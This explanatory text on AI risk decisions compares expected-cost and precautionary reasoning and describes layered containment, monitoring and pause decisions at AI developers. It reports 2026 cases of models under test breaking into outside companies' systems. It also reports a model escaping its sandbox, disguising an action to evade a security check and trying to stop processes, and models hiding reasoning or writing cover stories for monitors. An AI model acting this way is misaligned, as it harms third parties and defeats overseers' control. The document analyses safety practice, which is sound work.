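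A group led by Dar used this evidence to show that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Kent multiplied that by the world's population and got a limit of 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from another group, led by Busza, corresponded to 60,000 expected deaths. In an early draft, Busza's group had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew the reassurance after Kent criticised it.

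Dar's group also said that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. These numbers are upper limits, like the one the rule of three gives for a model that passes every test, and the true risk may be far lower. Kent objects to calling such a limit reassuring without first deciding how low it needs to be. Based on a comparison with official limits on radiation risk, he suggests that the risk should be at most one in a million billion per year, even for people who place no value on future generations.

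The cosmic-ray argument also had a gap. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Correcting for it didn't reveal a danger, as they still got an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year.

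Dar's argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of a mistake in the whole argument, far more than the risk it was supposed to limit.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create a black hole. Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments against the danger, each of which would still help if the earlier ones failed. They argued that such a black hole would quickly evaporate, that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge, and that any kind able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small can describe the risk only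 if the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues thought the three-part argument was much stronger than a single one, but still not enough. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume this without a further argument. A physicist could reply that there was no evidence for stable black holes, so the chance was far below 0.15% even if the safety paper had mistakes. This chance is the hardest number in the formula to estimate, and the verdict on the collider depends on it.

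### Fat tails

In the invented case, the worst possible loss was $500 billion. Suppose instead that nobody knows the upper limit:

| Size of loss | Chance, thin tail | Adds to expected cost | Chance, fat tail | Adds to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001% | $0.1 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion |

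The worst outcomes add little to the total when the tail is thin, but when it is fat, each row of the table adds as much as the one before, so the total keeps growing as rows are added.

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite when people have little experience of extreme outcomes. A few decades of data can't show how quickly the probability of warming falls as the warming gets more extreme, and this uncertainty gives the estimated distribution a "fat tail", in which the probability falls slowly. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, with no limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, which implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this result the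 "dismal theorem". He didn't take the infinity literally and discussed capping the loss at something like the value of human lives, but the amount society should give up then depends heavily on where the cap is set.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and people regard near-zero consumption as almost infinitely bad. If they did, they would pay nearly everything they have to avoid even a tiny chance of it, and they don't behave that way about other risks. He agreed with Weitzman about how much the choice of probability distribution matters.

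Nordhaus's reply deals with the infinity, but a large finite loss can still dominate the calculation. Jones avoids the problem by giving each life a fixed value, so even extinction has a limited cost. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, the legal scholar Phillips-Robins (2022) wants American agencies to keep using cost-benefit analysis for extreme risks. But when the result depends on a very low probability of a very large loss, he would also require them to give reasons that don't rely on the numbers.

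### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Philosophers call a more extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a thousand lives in return. You don't believe it, so the stranger promises to save a trillion lives, then many more. If you decide by multiplying probability by value, and your doubt doesn't grow as fast as the promise, you eventually have to hand over the wallet.

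Someone could use the same reasoning to justify stopping any AI project by claiming that it threatens enough future people. Shulman and Thornley reject such arguments as a basis for government policy, because governments that followed them would impose extreme sacrifices on people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept that.

One solution is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. The limit would have to apply to the total probability, because small risks add up when a company keeps taking them, and somebody would have to track that total.

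Ord and colleagues treat risks with no plausible mechanism differently. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and neither seems more likely, so the two risks cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that has already broken out of a browser's sandbox, because there is a clear way that releasing it could lead to more attacks.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection doesn't really apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That reply is fair for estimates of 5% or 10%, but weaker when someone uses the number of possible future people to make a very small change in risk look important.

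### Where precaution and probability part

Neither approach requires proof of harm before acting. In the invented case, anyone who believes *p* is above 0.4% should delay the model, and the Rio version of precaution would probably recommend the same. Tomasik, who criticises simple versions of the principle in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, still favours going slowly with radically new technology. If the technology works, people can use it for a very long time, so a short delay loses little of the benefit, while a disaster could be permanent.

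The two approaches give different answers when the danger looks unlikely or the precaution is expensive. Tomasik imagines two pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. The first study suggests that its pesticide probably causes cancer, and the second finds no sign of this. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise has to treat both pesticides alike, while one who uses probabilities of harm, say 90% and 40%, can concentrate on the first. If *p* were 0.1% in the invented case, expected cost would favour release, but a company that refused to accept any realistic chance of a $500 billion loss would still delay.

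Supporters of precaution say that nobody can honestly assign a probability to such risks. Phillips-Robins answers that people who have to choose can't avoid probabilities. A company that releases the model is acting as if *p* were below 0.4%, even if it has never written down a number. Every decision therefore implies a view about *p*, but there may be no good grounds for that view.

The best argument for precaution here may be that estimates are easy to bias. A company that wants to release its model could lower each of the four figures in the hacking chain by a third. No single change would look unreasonable, but together they would cut the estimated risk by 80%. A rule written in advance, such as a capability threshold, is harder to adjust quietly. The best argument for using probabilities is that it forces people to count the harm that precautions do, and can show when a precaution is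 no longer worth that harm.

| | Precaution | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | A serious harm is plausible enough | The precaution prevents more expected harm than it causes |
| What decision-makers need to know | Which harms they won't accept, how much evidence to require, and which remedy is proportionate | The chance and size of the harm, how much of it the precaution would prevent, and what the precaution costs |
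| How it goes wrong | It blocks useful things because of remote dangers | It gives a precise answer based on bad guesses |

A company can use both, for example by letting a threshold trigger temporary safeguards and then using probabilities to decide whether to keep them.

Neither approach works well for an ability that nobody has listed, but a developer can keep a record of its surprises. If three of its last ten models had a serious ability that nobody had planned for, it could start with an estimate of about 30% for the next one. It wouldn't know how bad the next surprise would be, but a chance that high would justify easy precautions that work against many kinds of harm, such as limiting what a new model can reach before anyone has tested it.

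## Containing a model whose abilities are not yet known

*Containment* means limiting what a model can reach or affect while people train, test or use it. A developer has to set these limits before testing shows how strong the model is, because testing is one of the riskiest things a developer does with a model. To measure hacking skill, testers give the model tools and a target and tell it to attack. They often switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have. A model that is better at hacking than expected may be able to break out of the test environment.

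Results from the previous model help only a little in deciding how to contain a new one. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, one model produced 2 working exploits and the next produced 181, so an environment that contained the first might not contain the second. A cautious developer plans for a model much more capable than it forecasts. But very tight limits also make the test less informative, because testers can't observe what a model would do with tools or a network it doesn't have.

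### The layers and what each one assumes

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter requirements for the company's own research.

The innermost layer is isolated computing. Engineers run model-written code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment, so that a harmful program can damage only what is inside. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for all work that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code, and for software that a model's output might compromise. This layer depends on the model being unable to find a flaw in the sandbox software, and nobody can be sure of that when the model's hacking skill is unknown.

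If the sandbox fails, restrictions on networks and tools limit the harm by keeping the model away from other people's computers. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the permissions that are always on. These protections depend on engineers knowing about every connection and configuring each one correctly.

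The third layer protects the model's parameters, also called its *weights*. A thief who copies them can run the model without any monitoring. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though we can't infer from that count how many remain. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. Protecting the weights also depends on the people and programs with legitimate access being trustworthy, and those programs increasingly include AI models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

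Monitoring limits how long a model can misbehave before anyone responds. In OpenAI's new system, small classifiers check the model's activations at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its readable reasoning and the whole course of the task.

A single stage would give staff too many false alarms. If ten runs in a million were dangerous, a detector that caught nine of them but also flagged one harmless run in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms. If a second stage dismissed 99% of those and kept eight of the nine real ones, staff would have about 18 cases to investigate, nearly half of them real. But two of the ten dangerous runs would go undetected.

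OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model to produce output), though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't say what share of its total computing it now monitors. If that share were a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

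For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. Before the incident, monitoring focused on internal use and the largest training runs and did not cover every test with tools.

Monitoring relies on misbehaviour leaving visible signs, which becomes less certain as models' reasoning gets harder to read. It also relies on the model being unable to interfere with the monitor. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems in July, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

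This also shows why developers can't just multiply the layers' failure rates. Four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. They aren't independent when getting through one layer helps a model get through another.

The last layer is people with the authority to stop a run. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so an hour could pass between the system surfacing a concern and the pause. Astra took between 12 and 29 hours to develop its attacks on a browser and an operating system. A pause within an hour may be fast enough to stop a model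 that is still looking for a way to escape, but not one that already has a working exploit.

The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on staff who want to keep an evaluation running after an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to establish that the alert was false. The rule still depends on their judgement, and people under pressure to finish a run may be too quick to call an alert false.

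### When models under test reached real systems

Four companies disclosed in 2026 that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems:

| Developer | Whose systems the models reached | What the testers had assumed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a customer of Modal Labs, and a user of another service | That the test environment would hold | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, which OpenAI later traced to its own agents |
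| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | That a partner's test environment had no internet access | Anthropic reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | One other company | That a partner had configured the test correctly | Meta disclosed it in August |
| Google | Three companies | That the test would not touch real companies | Google disclosed it in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |

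The Hugging Face attack is the best documented. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was the main driver. According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

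On 19 July, days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and that the company blames a failure of alignment as much as one of security. The two failures may have reinforced each other. During one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some earned rewards for tasks they completed this way. Training in an insecure environment can therefore teach a model to look for security weaknesses, and that model may then need stronger containment than its developer planned for.

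Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the earlier warnings and the break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done on its own network, on Hugging Face's network and to others.

OpenAI says its retrospective testing shows that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had effective protection but did not use it in the tests where it was most needed. OpenAI has since built a simulated version of the hardest tasks from that evaluation, with decoy targets nearby. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognises a decoy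 might behave differently towards a real target.

Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until it looked for them. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, all involving test environments run by Irregular, which also tested Astra. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes them to a "configuration error" that gave the models internet access. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a random check of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including at least one of the six.

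Outsiders couldn't be relied on to notice the intrusions either. The State of AI reports that the earliest took place in April and that two of the three organisations had not detected them.

The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped. Anthropic says this fits a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, but that it needs more tests to be confident. Three cases can't show much, but they do show a danger in telling a model that it is in an exercise, because the model may keep believing this after the exercise has reached real computers.

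Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. A model Meta was developing got onto the internet because an independent testing company misconfigured something, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* identifies that company as Irregular too. Developers hire outside testers partly for an independent check, but if several use the same tester, its mistakes can affect them all.

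KTVU reports that Google's model broke into three companies in May, each time using credentials that were easy to guess or already public. A model with modest hacking skill can do harm if it can reach poorly protected systems, so a low score on a hard exploit test is a weak reason to relax the network limits.

### The comparison with biosafety levels

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the four biosafety levels used by laboratories that work with microbes. Level 1 is for microbes that aren't known to make healthy adults ill. Most laboratory work with the bacteria that cause tuberculosis belongs at level 3, where the laboratory keeps air flowing inward, because people can catch the disease by breathing the bacteria in. Ebola belongs at level 4, where researchers work in sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. Biologists choose the precautions based on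 what they already know about the microbe, such as how it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists.

AI developers usually have to choose precautions before they know what a model can do. Biologists sometimes do too. Under American guidelines, laboratories handle a microbe closely related to one that requires biosafety level 4 at that level until they have enough data to decide where it belongs. The equivalent for AI would be to start each new model under the strictest limits that any close predecessor needed, and relax them only when tests justify it. OpenAI did something like this with Astra in August, when it applied its strictest controls before reaching a final classification, although it did so because of Astra's own early test results.

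Containing a model differs from containing a virus because a virus can't study the filter that holds it. A virus gets out through air, liquids, waste, animals or people, and a good filter will stop even a virus that nobody has identified. A model with strong hacking skills can look for weaknesses in the software that contains it, so the strength of the containment depends partly on the ability that the developer is trying to measure. Removing a network cable is closer to using a laboratory filter, since it keeps the model off that connection however skilled the model is.

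### Whether perfect containment is possible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human) is impossible in principle. The proof builds on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

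The argument about harm has four steps:

1. Assume that someone has a checker that always finishes and correctly says whether any given program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does no harm if T runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

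*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, says that no such number exists. The program is safe if the conjecture is true. Tests of up to a million steps find nothing wrong with it, but proving it safe would mean proving the conjecture.

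He also shows that someone who watches a program for long enough will catch any forbidden action it takes, but no checking procedure can clear every safe program. A checker can determine whether a program is safe for a limited time, such as a million steps, because the program can take only a limited number of actions in that time. In the worst case, though, this takes about as much work as running the program for the whole time.

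*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, argues that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem, and researchers have similarly proved that a particular operating system does what its designers intended. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

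*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) likewise recommends building models with guarantees from the start instead of trying to check an arbitrary one afterwards. Today's developers do neither. They train networks whose workings they can't interpret, then let those networks write and run code. CSER itself accepts that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, even if no theorem shows that they must be.

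Pérez-Acle describes his theorems as worst-case results, and in simulations with 2.2 million random programs he found that the problem cases come from adversaries and are not typical. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for a model that might deliberately write a program to fool its checker.

The theorem also matters less to the layers described above than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy both blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. The second condition makes prediction necessary. A sandbox without a network connection blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones, so nobody has to predict which are which. But blocking harmless messages makes a model less useful, and complete isolation would make it useless. Pérez-Acle proposes a compromise in which a gatekeeper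 works from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, instead of trying to judge every program.

None of the failures reported in 2026 required a program to be impossible to predict. Some came from a misconfigured connection, and OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks beforehand. Better engineering could have prevented these failures without contradicting any theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues point out in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier draft of their paper, that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident in them for all practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

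The published paper concludes that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must accept, at best, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Amodei takes a similar view of AI risks in general. He wrote in November 2026 that companies can never reduce them to zero but can make them very small with the right choices. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice will be enough for future ones.

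## Pausing, limiting access and resuming

Containment gives a developer time to find out what it has trained. If it finds a worrying ability or behaviour, it has to decide what to do with the model, and each option leaves some risk in place:

| Option | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with stronger safeguards | The misuse and misbehaviour that the safeguards catch | Whatever they miss |
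| Restrict who can use the model | Use by people the developer hasn't vetted | Stolen access, and misbehaviour by the model itself |
| Keep the model internal | Misuse by customers | Theft, and accidents in the company's own work |
| Remove the ability | Harm that depends on that ability | Other abilities, and the chance that someone restores this one |
| Pause training | Further growth in the model's abilities | Risks from the copies that already exist |
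| Abandon the model | Harm from this model, if the company deletes every copy | The knowledge of how to train another |

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried most of these, often several at once.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model then misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed.

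Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. In one evaluation, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's rules called for publishing them on a public website. It followed the task's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and published the results. In another case, a security check blocked one of its actions, so it disguised the action until the check no longer detected it, and told the user what it was doing.

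The existing controls judged one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had noticed that its models retained instructions less well on long tasks, so it trained this one to retain them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

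OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged every action they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This is a sensible way to end a pause, but the published evidence is limited. OpenAI does not report a catch rate or the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to estimate how often serious failures might still occur. One of the "low-severity" misses was an attempt to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because the command timed out. When the monitor pauses a task, the user, who probably wants the task finished, decides whether it was a false alarm.

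The repairs also covered only one setting. The day after OpenAI published this account, it announced the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a hacking test.

### What the companies held back in 2026

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | February to June | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Monitoring, alignment and security had to catch up |
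| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The roll-out of a new model | From 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| Anthropic's next model | The start of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protection of the weights, and alignment |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the general public. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which thezvi, in *AI #172*, describes as a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards. Anthropic had therefore used the time to prepare a safer version for everyone, which is one of the better reasons for a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Restricting a release does not stop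 people who can get round the restriction. According to the same commentary, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding the model back.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August was the first time it had halted any part of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to deploy, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that staff assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller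 experimental runs on 1 September.

OpenAI required the training environment to meet a higher standard before it restarted. Engineers can inspect an environment more easily than they can establish what a model can do, but an inspection can also miss flaws. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

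According to the same report, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built the control into the systems that run its models, so it works even if a project's researchers never wrote a way to shut their work down. Under the alert rule described earlier, staff may take 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false, so the decision can take far longer than the shutdown.

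A week after the September incident, OpenAI halted the roll-out of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had approved and released the original Astra less than four weeks earlier, but that did not commit it to releasing the next model.

### Training or release?

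Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November, but reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says it was the public release of the company's latest model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, calls it a delay in training.

Lotz is right about the six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model, and that no incident prompted this. The confusion probably arose because Amodei's essay also mentions two other delays. As Johnson's quotations show, Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect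 misuse. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The two delays address different dangers. Delaying a release protects the public from a model that already exists, while delaying pretraining means there is no new model to steal or misuse for six weeks. The pretraining delay does not reduce the risk from the models Anthropic already has.

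Tech Trenches points out that outsiders also can't check the dates, because only Anthropic knew when training was due to start and only it will know when training does start. However, the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, which also suggests that the company expected it to cost something.

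### Models that some staff would never release

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

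According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what most staff at two large companies think. But their account is consistent with OpenAI's published finding that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

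One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell the public only products based on them. This would make it harder for customers to misuse the models, but it would not have prevented the worst accidents of 2026, since the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

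Internal models may need tighter control than released ones. According to the November document, staff can give a model access to OpenAI's code, internal messages and infrastructure. The models customers use don't have this access. A company that doesn't release its best model also has a strong incentive to use it for AI research, which could produce a more capable model before anyone understands the current one.

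As a partial remedy, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Mathur reports that safety, alignment and security work are exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is short for this purpose, since OpenAI took longer than that to establish whether Astra had reached its Critical threshold, even though it already knew which ability to look for.

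### Taking an ability out

Removing a dangerous ability would be better than restricting a model if it worked, because developers could then release the model with its other abilities. They can try to do this by filtering the training data so that the model never learns the ability, or by *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose it.

Filtering requires the developer to know what to leave out before training starts. It is therefore more promising for a listed danger with a recognisable body of text, such as methods for producing a virus. It offers little protection against an ability nobody foresaw. If testers discover such an ability in a finished model, the developer would have to identify the text responsible and pay for another training run. If Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements, as Anthropic believes, there may be no separate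 body of text to remove. Leaving out enough code to prevent the skill would also make the model worse at fixing software flaws.

Developers can try unlearning after they find an unexpected capability, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the ability or only stopped showing it. In the experiment described earlier, a little fine-tuning recovered nearly everything that researchers had trained six small models to hide. That training wasn't meant to remove anything, so the result doesn't measure how well unlearning works, but it does show that a low score straight after unlearning is weak evidence that the ability is gone.

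A better test is to try to restore the ability. The developer can fine-tune the treated model on examples of the dangerous task, and do the same with a similar model that never had the ability. Suppose the second model needs 10,000 examples to reach a certain score and the treated one needs 500. Then most of the ability was probably still there, and someone who stole the weights could recover it with little training. If both need about 10,000, there is much stronger evidence that the removal worked. Even then, a search tool may give the model access to the removed facts.

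The companies' accounts of the cases above describe restrictions, refusals and monitoring, but not removing the capabilities themselves. Mathur reports that Anthropic is changing its pretraining data. OpenAI also made changes during pretraining for Astra, but the stated aim in both cases was better alignment. Such changes affect how likely a model is to misbehave but do not settle what it can do.

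### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should give a new model to a few people, watch what happens, and widen access only as it fixes the problems. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*.

Employee use is more likely than a small test to reveal failures that are rare but not extremely rare. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, a test of 3,000 sessions will probably miss it. If a thousand employees each ran ten sessions a day, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of them would encounter the failure within three days. Their real work may also bring out behaviour that the model would not show if it recognised a test.

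But an error may harm people who did not agree to the trial. When OpenAI's model published its results, the company closed the submission quickly, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method. Six later record entries cite it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also adopted it. This did no harm because the method was a better way to train a small language model. Closing the submission would have been just as ineffective at containing a working exploit. Only some of OpenAI's staff had access to the model, but its effects reached people outside the company within hours or days at most.

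Staged release also reveals common failures first. A failure that happens once in ten million sessions will probably not appear until millions of people have access, when it may do the most damage. Early users may also behave differently from later ones, since employees and vetted defenders are unlikely to try what a criminal would.

Releasing a model in stages is a good way to find errors that are small, visible and reversible. A developer still has to test for irreversible errors before the first stage. Staged release also depends on being able to withdraw the model. A company can do this with a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did, but not with one whose parameters it has published.

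### Who ends a pause, and on what evidence

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision, according to OpenAI's framework. The people who can overrule the safety staff are therefore also responsible for revenue. Anthropic will also judge its own progress on safety. It has said it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied by January, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

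Outside evaluators could make these decisions easier to trust. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as saved copies of models, source code and monitoring systems. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Evaluators with this access could tell the public if a company resumed training too early, but they could not stop the company. Zvi adds that companies have not given evaluators the full "employee-like" access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

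Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block both releases and internal training if the risk is unacceptable. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power, because under the law a developer could resume training sooner by building better safeguards. Zvi supports mandatory testing but asks who would set the standard. A company could write a risk report that technically complied with such a law without revealing much.

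Any of these judges would need a standard of evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a *safety case*, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI admits it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge at each level. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

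The investigation should probably come first, since a developer that doesn't know why a failure happened can't be confident that it has fixed the cause. The developer then has to test the fix on failures that weren't used to design it. For example, if engineers train a model on all twenty known incidents and it passes tests based on them, it may have learned only those cases. Setting ten aside for testing would give a fairer test. OpenAI says that improving on its incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it published no figures.

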